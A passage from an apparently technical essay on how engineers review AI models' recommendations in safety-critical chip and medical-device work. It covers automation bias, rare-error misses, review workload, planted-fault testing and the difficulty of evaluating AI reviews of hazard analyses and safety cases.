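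The engineer had 14 seconds to notice the error, which is long enough to read the entry but not to open the code that controls sleep. They may have studied the whole group of signals beforehand, but the record would look the same if they hadn't. Adding a box marked "I have checked the evidence" wouldn't help much, since an engineer in a hurry would tick it too.

### What an effective review needs

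To catch this error, the engineer has to know enough about the watchdog to find the reason suspicious. They also need time to investigate it, access to the RTL, the specification and the firmware rather than only the model's summary of them, and the authority to refuse approval even when that delays the project.

Reviewers also need to form their own judgment, which is the condition a model's advice threatens most directly. If an engineer first reads "software sets this signal once at start-up", they will probably ask whether that sounds right, and for most configuration signals it does. They would have to look for the answer if they were asked "when can this signal change?" instead.

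A review can fail if any one of these is missing. Even the watchdog's designer can't review an item properly in 14 seconds, and a whole afternoon isn't enough for a new graduate who doesn't know that the chip sleeps.

### Independence under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 already requires some checks to be independent. The standard calls these checks confirmation measures, and 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)* explains the three kinds. A confirmation review examines a key document, such as the hazard analysis, the safety concept or the safety case. A functional safety audit examines the company's processes. A functional safety assessment evaluates whether the product achieves functional safety and whether its safety measures are suitable and effective.

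The standard defines four levels of independence and demands stricter ones at higher ASILs:

| Level | Who may carry out the check |
|---|---|
| I0 | The check is advisable; if it takes place, somebody other than the author does it |
| I1 | Somebody other than the author |
| I2 | Somebody from another team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Somebody from another department or organisation, independent in management, resources and release authority |

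I2 and I3 mainly protect the reviewer's authority to refuse, because an engineer can more easily reject work when its author has a different manager. They can make it harder to find a competent reviewer, since someone from another department is less likely to know what `wdog_pause` does. None of the definitions sets a minimum review time.

Independence levels such as I3 concern a person's place in the organisation, not what that person has read. Two engineers from different companies could satisfy I3 yet both start from the same model's summary. If the summary is wrong, they may both accept it, for the same reasons that two similar models work poorly as a pair of checks.

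A confirmation review doesn't normally examine individual waivers either. According to 42how, confirmation reviews and audits establish whether the company developed its safety measures as the standard requires, while the assessment judges whether those measures are any good. A reviewer could correctly find that the safety case is complete and that the waiver procedure complies, even though the waiver for `wdog_pause` hides a fault.

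### Automation bias, wandering attention and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without adequately checking it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the engineer did with `wdog_pause`. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the tool didn't flag it, for example by skimming RTL that a reviewer model has passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that conventional automation had already led to both in aviation and other settings, and that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

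Automation bias may be weaker among engineers than the headline studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

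People lose vigilance during a long, monotonous search, whether or not they receive advice. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people from the general population search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first experiment to test this found that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that other experiments found similar increases, from about 10% to between 30% and 40%, and that in earlier studies radiologists and airport screeners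 were affected in much the same way as novices. This happens mostly because people demand more evidence before reporting a target. They often stop searching sooner too, although making them search longer may not be enough to prevent the extra misses. In *No stone unturned*, participants rotated virtual cubes to look for a T on one side. They missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even though they searched just as long before reporting that there was none.

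All this is only indirect evidence for chip design, because judging a waiver takes reasoning, whereas spotting a T among Ls takes perception. Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, which an engineer who approves waivers seldom does. On the other hand, wrong waivers can be far rarer than the targets in any of these experiments. The lenient model in the waiver example recommended about 9,450 waivers, of which one, on average, was wrong.

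### Ten thousand recommendations in a week

Suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, and an engineer needs two minutes to check each one properly. That is 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours, which would occupy one person for more than eight weeks. The schedule allows less:

| Time in the schedule | Time for each recommendation | Recommendations that could get a full two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 333 hours | 2 minutes | 10,000 |
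| 167 hours | 1 minute | 5,000 |
| 40 hours | 14 seconds | 1,200 |
| 8 hours | 3 seconds | 240 |

In 40 hours, the engineer can spend 14 seconds on each of the 10,000 recommendations, or check 1,200 properly and sign the other 8,800 unread. If ten recommendations are wrong and the engineer picks the 1,200 at random, nearly nine of the ten will be signed unread on average, and there is a 28% chance that all ten will be. Either way, the company ends up with 10,000 signatures, and the records don't show which items were properly checked.

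Even with the full 333 hours, the engineer would find one wrong recommendation for every 33 hours of careful work. After a few hundred sound recommendations in a row, the engineer can reasonably expect the next one to be sound, and it is hard to keep checking as carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when repeated requests make approval a reflex, long before anything visibly goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, have identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

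False alarms also make reviewers less attentive. In a mostly correct design, most objections from several of the models Mahmud tested would be wrong, and engineers who repeatedly dismiss wrong objections tend to dismiss valid ones quickly too. Engineers using a model that raises many false alarms but rarely misses a fault therefore learn to ignore its warnings and to assume a design is sound when it raises none.

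Improving the model is still worthwhile. If ten recommendations in 10,000 are wrong and the engineer catches 90% of them, one error remains. If a better model makes only one error and the engineer, now less alert, catches it half the time, half an error remains on average. The chip is safer, but human approval now removes half an error instead of nine and still takes 333 hours. A company that still claims a 90% catch rate in its safety argument, based on measurements with the old model, would be overstating its defences.

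### Programmers checking a model's work

No controlled study seems to have watched chip engineers approve a model's recommendations. The nearest evidence comes from software.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. All but one were working professionals. The researchers planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in twelve short programs. The developers wrote 24 reviews unaided, 24 starting from a review by GPT-4, and 24 starting from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the reviews in this last group themselves but presented them as automatically generated.

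| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had found the rest at their unaided rate of one half, they would have reached about 71%. They reached only 50% because they concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on and found few other planted problems. The extra problems in their reports were mostly minor. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

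The 71% is a rough benchmark, since it mixes an average with a median and assumes that the problems GPT-4 missed were no harder than the others. Tufano and colleagues also warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few. The developers kept 89% of the points GPT-4 raised, but most of those points were valid, so the figure doesn't measure how gullible they were. A current model would find more of the planted problems than GPT-4 did, which would raise the total, but nothing suggests that people would search harder for what the model missed.

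*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to the approval queue. The 36 participants were Python users, mostly of intermediate skill, rather than professional engineers. Each completed six small tasks with a coding agent, whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes faulty in a way that passed the supplied checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

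Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. When they missed a fault, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so this doesn't prove that five more minutes would have exposed the faults they missed.

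Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden faults, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company should therefore choose approvers for their knowledge of the design rather than their experience with the tool.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after visibly broken code, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

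Expectations can also affect what people look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) judged code labelled as a model's work by different criteria from code they thought a person had written. Those with more trust in AI expected fewer logical errors in the model's code. One test manager paid little attention to such code unless there was time to spare, believing that models make mistakes of quality and humans make mistakes of logic. That belief would be dangerous in hardware, because models misread signal widths and timing.

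### Indirect evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have run more trials with deliberately wrong advice. Their results apply only indirectly here, since a physician reading a case description has no simulator or prover to check the advice.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of physicians in Pakistan, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered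 recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points on each. But the trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study of 27 radiologists that compared the effects of right and wrong advice on readers with different levels of experience. The advice came from a simulated AI, whose first ten suggestions were always correct, to win the readers' trust. After that, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group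 rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the advice was wrong.

Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 assessments with AI advice and reversed their first judgment in 67, correcting an error in 29 and replacing a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all assessments. Because the total includes assessments where the advice was right, the 7% isn't comparable with the radiologists' results. Time pressure didn't change this rate, but it made the errors larger.

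### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Judging before seeing the model's answer** has the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which people who had to decide first relied less on wrong advice, and Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an automated review only after the human reviewer has finished. This saves no time, because the reviewer still does a full review. It may also be unpopular. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred to have the model's review first, although that depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

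The order in which the AI and the human give their opinions may matter less than these experiments suggest. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But physicians could improve on average and still make more errors when the AI is wrong, and those are the cases that matter for the brake controller.

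**Planting known faults in the live queue** has experimental support, though not from engineering. Airport screening software already projects images of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, tells screeners at once when they have found one, and records how many they find. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 trials. Adding 50 trials with a known target, followed by feedback, significantly improved detection of the real targets without adding many false alarms.

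A chip company may benefit less from planting faults. The 50 extra trials raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%, and Becker and colleagues think they helped by changing what people expected to see. Planting 50 faults among 10,000 waivers would raise the share by only half a percentage point. The extra trials also helped mainly with targets that resembled the planted ones, so an engineer who keeps finding planted waivers with missing synchronisers may get no better at doubting a false claim that a signal never changes.

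Planted faults measure engineers' attention, so they are useful even if they don't improve it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes them as direct evidence of whether users still catch errors. If an engineer approves 20 of 50 planted waivers, the company knows how weak its second line of defence is. Even if the engineer catches all 50, the miss rate on similar faults could still be almost 6%. A script has to withdraw every planted waiver before the build, or the test itself could let a fault through.

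**Sampling accepted items** means having a second engineer recheck a random sample of approved recommendations without seeing the first engineer's comments. The case for it rests on arithmetic rather than on experiments with people. If the engineer checks 299 recommendations, which takes about ten hours, and all are sound, the company can claim with the usual 95% confidence that less than 1% of the approvals are wrong. Among 10,000 approvals, there could still be almost 100 errors. If only ten are wrong, the sample will contain none of them about 74% of the time. Sampling can therefore show that approval has become careless, but it is a poor way to find a small number of faults.

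**Requiring evidence instead of explanations** makes checking easier. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more as an answer gets harder to check. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. A prover's counterexample or a recorded signal makes checking that easy. If a trace shows `wdog_pause` rising as the chip goes to sleep, the engineer can see within the 14 seconds that the model's reason is wrong.

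Showing reviewers more material doesn't necessarily give them better evidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking agents' work. Participants missed small but important errors in a long log of the agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that judged such a display by whether its engineers liked it would probably be misled.

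A warning about the particular case may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians, half of whom saw ChatGPT-5.1's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three different models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. In chip design, a green light would be misleading whenever the rating models made the same mistake as the model they were rating.

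**Limiting volume** has the least direct evidence, since none of these studies varied the size of the queue, but the other remedies don't work without it. Nobody can form an independent judgment in 14 seconds. One way to spend the 40 hours would be:

| Work | Items | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Checking real recommendations | 1,000 | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Checking planted faults mixed in with them | 50 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
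| Second engineer's check of a random sample | 150 | 5 hours |

The team then has to hold back the other 9,000 recommendations unless it can fix their common cause or give each one its own proof. The delay will be unwelcome, but nobody was really checking those recommendations under the original plan. Zheng and colleagues expect engineers to remain essential for resolving ambiguous intent, reviewing high-impact decisions and setting sign-off criteria. The 1,000 should therefore include the recommendations where a mistake could affect braking and no tool can settle the question.

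### Starting with a reviewer

A cautious company may use a model first to review human work, and let it write RTL or propose waivers only later, if at all. There is a good case for this, because a model that only reviews, like NVIDIA's reviewer of requirements, can't put a fault into the work directly. The company can also measure the model's misses and false alarms on its own designs while the old checks remain in place.

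Human reviewers and models also seem to find different problems. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 739 comments by human reviewers on 240 software changes with ChatGPT-4's reviews of the same changes. The model recommended about 2.4 times as many improvements, but found only 10% of the problems that people had raised. Newer models would surely overlap more with human reviewers. The result supports using a model in addition to a human reviewer, but not in place of one.

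Brian Neff, an engineer at Liquid Instruments, which sells AI-assisted test equipment, gave EEWorld similar advice. He suggests starting with a problem the engineer has already solved, and supervising the model as closely as a new colleague until it has proved reliable. After thousands of successful applications, he says, engineers can put that effort elsewhere.

The analogy fails at that last step. A technical director can ask a new engineer why they made a decision, and an engineer who proves reliable this year will be much the same person next year, but a provider can replace a model overnight. Thousands of successes are also weak evidence about rare faults, and they lead people to stop checking.

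The stronger objection is that a model can weaken human review even when it has no permission to edit and nobody has cut the reviewers' hours. The developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues had the same task and as much time as before, but they still narrowed their search to the places GPT-4 had marked. The effect may start early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later, so a pilot project on easy modules, where the model is nearly always right, could give reviewers bad habits before they reach the difficult ones.

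Reviewer-first deployment is still the better choice, provided the company hides the model's findings until the engineer has submitted their own. This uses up the time a manager may have hoped to save, but it produces a separate record of what people find unaided. If engineers found 14 of every 20 planted faults before the model was introduced and find 9 a year later, their review has deteriorated, even if engineers and model together now find more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. It would be sensible to include some modules that the model never reviews, since engineers who expect a second opinion may read less carefully.

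## Reviewing requirements, hazards and safety cases without an answer key

A simulator or a prover can confirm that a fault planted in RTL is real, but no tool can confirm that a hazard is missing or that a safety argument is weak. Companies already use models on such material, as NVIDIA does with its requirements reviewer.

A **hazard analysis** identifies how a system could harm people and what could lead to that harm. **Failure modes and effects analysis** (FMEA) goes through a system's parts or functions one at a time and records how each could fail and what would follow. A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

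In RTL review, the specification defines what "correct" means, but a hazard analysis has no comparable reference. A reviewer cannot tell from a list of 40 hazards alone whether it omits a fatal one.

### Questions that have a checkable answer

Many questions about these documents have a definite answer. A reviewer can check whether a requirement is linked to a test, and whether two documents give the same pressure limit in the same unit. Two requirements clearly contradict each other if a pump must stop after a fault under one and keep running under the other. But competent engineers can disagree about whether a hazard is credible, a risk is acceptable or the evidence is strong enough.

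Conventional software can answer some of the checkable questions if the information is in a form it can read. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph that links each requirement to its implementation, verification, the resulting evidence and a clause of ISO 26262. A language model would read the documents and draft the entries, and a program could then find any missing links. The paper offers this as a research direction and reports no experiments on it.

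In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly for emergency braking. A model reads the code and lists its events in order, such as "camera detects pedestrian" followed by "brake". Conventional software then checks the signals against the vehicle's signal catalogue and the order of events against written rules. The researchers demonstrate this on three deliberately flawed designs: one accelerates when it detects a pedestrian, one relies on a laser sensor although only the camera is in use, and one brakes before it has detected anyone. The checker can catch these flaws because somebody wrote a rule for each. If nobody had thought of cyclists, the checker would have no rule to apply, and if the model left out an event, the checker would examine the wrong sequence.

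How much a company can rely on a model therefore depends on what the model is asked to find. Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, rate uses of language models by how independently the model acts and how serious a wrong output would be. They give requirement consistency checks and design-review assistants as examples of low risk. That rating is reasonable for an assistant that looks for wrong units, which a later test may expose, but it is too low if the company counts on the assistant to notice a missing hazard. There may be no later test for a hazard that nobody listed.

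### One requirement for an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug through a tube into a patient at a set rate. If something blocks the tube, the patient stops receiving the drug, so the pump has to raise an alarm. An invented requirement might read:

*If the line to the patient is blocked, the pump shall sound an alarm within 60 seconds.*

Suppose the pump recognises a blockage when the pressure in the tube passes a limit. The tube stretches as the pressure rises, so the pump first has to push in some extra fluid. If the extra volume is *V* and the flow rate is *Q*, the delay before the alarm is

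$$t = \frac{V}{Q}$$

With 0.5 ml of extra fluid, the alarm sounds after 18 seconds at 100 ml an hour and after 30 minutes at 1 ml an hour. A laboratory that tested only the higher rate would report that the pump meets its requirement.

| | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can check | No test covers the alarm at low flow | The list of tests |
| The model can check | One document gives the pressure limit as 50 kPa and another as 50 mmHg, which is 7.5 times lower | The two documents |
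| The model can check | The pump must also run at 1 ml an hour, where the alarm takes 30 minutes | The calculation above |
| The model can suggest | When a nurse clears the blockage, the extra 0.5 ml enters the patient at once, which is half an hour's dose at the low rate | An experiment for the volume, a clinician for the harm |
| The model can suggest | Staff may not hear the alarm on a noisy ward | Observation in hospitals |
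| The model cannot establish | 60 seconds is soon enough for every drug and patient | Clinical evidence and judgment |
| The model cannot establish | The list of hazards is complete | Nothing |

A model may write all seven points with the same confidence. Engineers can separate them more easily if each point comes with its source. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, propose a record for this and use a blockage alarm as an example. After a software change, the model suggests that a delayed alarm could leave a patient with too little drug. The record lists the timing requirement, an earlier FMEA entry, a test and a complaint as sources. It also includes the assumption that staff rely on the alarm as their main signal, and a note that low flow rates need further review. An engineer merges the suggestion with an existing hazard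 and explains in the record that the hazard was already known but the change adds a new cause.

This lets an engineer check part of the judgment by opening the cited document to see whether it is current and supports the point. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have not yet tested the proposal. Their system flags suggestions with weak support in the company's documents, and a hazard that nobody has noticed before will usually have weak support. They send flagged suggestions to an expert for careful review rather than discarding them, but a team short of time might still accept the well-documented ones first and never reach the rest.

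### Experts rating a model's review

Yu and colleagues had four models review three safety cases and one security case, which covered the trajectory prediction in a self-driving platform, a lane management system, an infusion pump and a messaging server. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which now have successors. Each case was a tree of 24 to 76 elements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard way to lay out claims and the evidence for them. The models produced 960 reviews across four review criteria, three kinds of prompt and five runs.

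There was no answer key. Two assessors agreed on guidelines using a sample, and one of them then rated every review on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. DeepSeek-R1 got the best ratings overall. These are its averages when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review:

| What the model had to judge | How concretely it explained itself | Freedom from false statements | Usefulness |
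|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the evidence connects to the claims | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Whether the structure is sound | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Whether the argument is complete and unambiguous on the page | 1.25 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Whether the argument is convincing | 1.1 | 2.15 | 3.0 |

The explanations in the reviews were almost perfect, but the reviews were only moderately useful. They were most useful on structure, where most questions have checkable answers. On completeness, they tended to raise objections about documents that the case cited but the models had not been given.

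A rating like this can be high even if the review missed a gap, as long as the assessor missed it too. Some gaps in these cases were matters of fact, though. In the infusion pump's case, two claims shared the label G3. The claim that the design prevents overinfusion (too much drug) had no support, while the claim about underinfusion was supported. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the overinfusion claim as unsupported, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported. GPT-4.1 once listed all five duplicated labels in this case, but the models reliably found only about half of the duplicates in a case and sometimes struggled to find any unsupported claims. An engineer can find a duplicate label with a text search, so these misses give little reason to trust the models with subtler gaps.

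The four models also scored the quality of each case themselves, but they disagreed about individual cases. Their average scores were all middling, between 2.5 and 3.75, yet Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was negative in 9 of 12 comparisons between the models. A company therefore has no reason to treat one model's score as a measurement of a case's quality.

### When the experts disagree

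Human reviewers also disagree. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 172 objections, known as defeaters, that GPT-4 had written to two safety arguments, one for an adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One objection was that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single system for detecting beam loss. In the earlier experiment that produced the objections, two reviewers had separately rated each one from 0 to 2 on the flaw it described, where the flaw applied and why it mattered.

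For the reasons in the cruise control objections, the reviewers gave the same rating 42 times out of 75, or 56%. Given how often each reviewer used each rating, chance alone would produce about 57%. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.56 - 0.57}{1 - 0.57} \approx -0.02$$

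The highest of the six kappa values, for the location of the flaw in the cruise control argument, was 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when both reviewers give most items the same rating, as they did here, but the raw agreement of 56% is also poor. An evaluation against one expert's ratings would partly measure how closely the model resembles that expert.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate the objections, mainly using those where the reviewers had agreed, and tested it on those where they hadn't. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but they apparently counted a rating as right if it matched either reviewer. Against each reviewer separately, the software scored only between 0.43 and 0.69. In the test set, neither reviewer gave any flaw or reason a 0, and the software gave the top rating to 169 of 184. If one reviewer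 gives a 1 and the other gives a 2, a program that always gives a 2 will match one of them every time. The 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the software can tell a good objection from a poor one.

Both studies measure expert opinion of what a model wrote. Other evaluations compare a model's text with a reference text, for instance with BLEU, which counts shared runs of words. Gangopadhyay and colleagues consider such measures insufficient for safety work. "Alarm within 60 seconds" and "alarm within 60 minutes" differ by one word but set very different requirements, while "under-infusion" and "the patient receives too little drug" mean the same thing but have no words in common.

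### Known faults on a test bench

Abboush, Ouarrad and Rausch (2026), in *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models*, had a firmer standard because they injected the faults themselves. Their test bench connects an engine controller to a real-time simulation of the rest of the car. Under one sample requirement, the controller must limit the engine's torque to the driver's last plausible request if the pedal or throttle signals are implausible. Engine speed may not exceed the demanded value by more than 10% for longer than 500 milliseconds. Conventional software checks each recording against its requirement. If the recording fails, a language model receives a summary of the signals, including their averages, largest jumps and correlations, and names one of six faults.

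The researchers adapted four small open models to the task and tested them on 38 recordings. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B each identified 31 faults correctly (82%), and Qwen2.5 3B identified 29. Mistral 7B identified four, which is worse than guessing, because it gave most recordings the same label. Because the test used only 38 recordings, the true success rate of the best models could be between about two-thirds and nine-tenths.

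Many of the errors were mix-ups between two faults that both affect the accelerator pedal signal and look alike in the summaries. Abboush and colleagues say that the explanations stayed plausible even when the label was wrong. They observed this but did not measure it, because they scored only the labels. It still matters to an engineer who has to decide which pedal fault to look for.

Every test recording contained one of the six faults, and the models had to choose among those six. The scores therefore don't measure how a model would handle a different fault, or two faults at once. They also can't measure how it would handle a wrong requirement, because the recording might then pass the first check and never reach the model. Hazard analysis has to identify failures before they happen, while this kind of diagnosis starts only after something has visibly failed.

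### Three substitutes for an answer key

Two engineers can estimate how many of a pump's hazards they have both missed by listing the hazards separately and comparing the lists. Suppose one lists 20 hazards, the other lists 24, and 16 appear on both. The second engineer found 80% of the first one's hazards. If that engineer also found 80% of all hazards, there are 24 / 0.8 = 30 in total. The two lists together contain 28, so about two are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

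The estimate assumes that the engineers worked independently and that all hazards are equally hard to think of. If both overlook the same difficult hazards, the estimate is too low. It fails completely if a model's fluent list of 20 hazards persuades both engineers to copy it. All 20 then appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20, and nothing seems to be missing, no matter what the model omitted. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore treat experts' lists as baselines rather than as the truth, and want disagreements recorded.

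A company can test a model on a past accident by giving it only the documents that existed beforehand and checking whether the hazards it lists include the one that caused the accident. The accident proves that the hazard was real, which agreement among experts can't do. But the model may have read about a public accident in training, so an unpublished complaint makes a better test.

Incident reports don't always identify a cause either. Gangopadhyay and colleagues mention TruDi, a surgical navigation system. After it gained AI functions, there were reports of wrong locations and injured patients, but the reports did not name AI as the cause. The company can't use such reports to decide whether "the AI gives a wrong location" belongs on the list. Marking can also be too generous, because "the alarm does not work as intended" matches nearly every recorded alarm incident. The company should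 count a match only if the model names the cause, the sequence of events and the harm. Even then, a model could identify every recorded pump accident and miss a hazard that the new software creates.

A company can come closest to a known-answer test by deleting some hazards from an expert list and asking the model what is missing. It also has to delete every other trace of those hazards. If a safety measure for overinfusion remains in the document with no hazard attached, the model can identify the missing hazard from that measure alone.

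Suppose a pump has 40 hazards and the experts have listed 30. To test a model, the company removes ten of the 30, and the model restores nine. The 90% score covers only hazards the experts had already thought of, and it would be the same even if the model found none of the ten they missed.

A model could also restore all ten removed hazards by producing 300 generic entries. In RTL review, the false rejection rate would reveal such a model, but here the company can't calculate that rate because it has no list that it knows to be complete. Any extra entry may be padding or a real hazard that everyone missed, and only an expert can decide which. Reviewing 300 entries at ten minutes each would take 50 hours. Limiting the list's length would discourage padding, but it might also exclude the rare hazard that the company most needs to find.

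### Whether a model's list broadens or narrows the analysis

People who favour using models for hazard analysis argue that models broaden it because they can quickly draw on far more examples than one team remembers. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that models can produce useful candidates quickly. In the data that Rohlinger and colleagues analysed, each reviewer gave the top rating to the reasons behind about 70% of GPT-4's objections. Some of the models' points seem useful. For the self-driving platform, DeepSeek-R1's output included the question of whether test logs used to support both a claim about design and a claim about operation covered both. But none of these results shows whether the engineers had already thought of the same points, and a model's list broadens the analysis only if it adds points they had missed.

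Models may narrow the analysis if people stop looking once they have a good list. The studies in the same review also report that models missed rare hazards and produced generic or duplicate entries, so the list is likely to be weakest where the team most needs help. The best evidence that people search less when given a list comes from software, where developers who started from GPT-4's code review concentrated on the lines it had marked. Hazard analysts may behave differently, since their methods often make them consider every part or function in turn. An FMEA, for example, has a row for the pressure sensor whether or not the model mentioned it. An open discussion of what could go wrong has no such structure, so a list provided beforehand could easily determine what the team discusses.

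The same model could have either effect, depending on when the team sees its list. Suppose engineers working alone would find 24 of 40 hazards, and the model lists 22, including six that the engineers would have missed. If the engineers finish their own list before reading the model's, the total is 30. If they read the model's list first and add only three of the eight hazards it lacks, the total is 25. That is one more than they would find alone, but it leaves out five hazards they would have found themselves.

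Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose to evaluate whether more of the entries are relevant and well supported, and whether experts spend less time searching. A longer list alone would not count as success. Their plan compares a plain prompt, a model that can search the company's documents, and the full system with expert review. All three use a model, so the comparison can't show whether people find less with a model than without one. The plan also calls for reference analyses by experts, which could provide that comparison if the experts write them without a model and are given the same amount of time.
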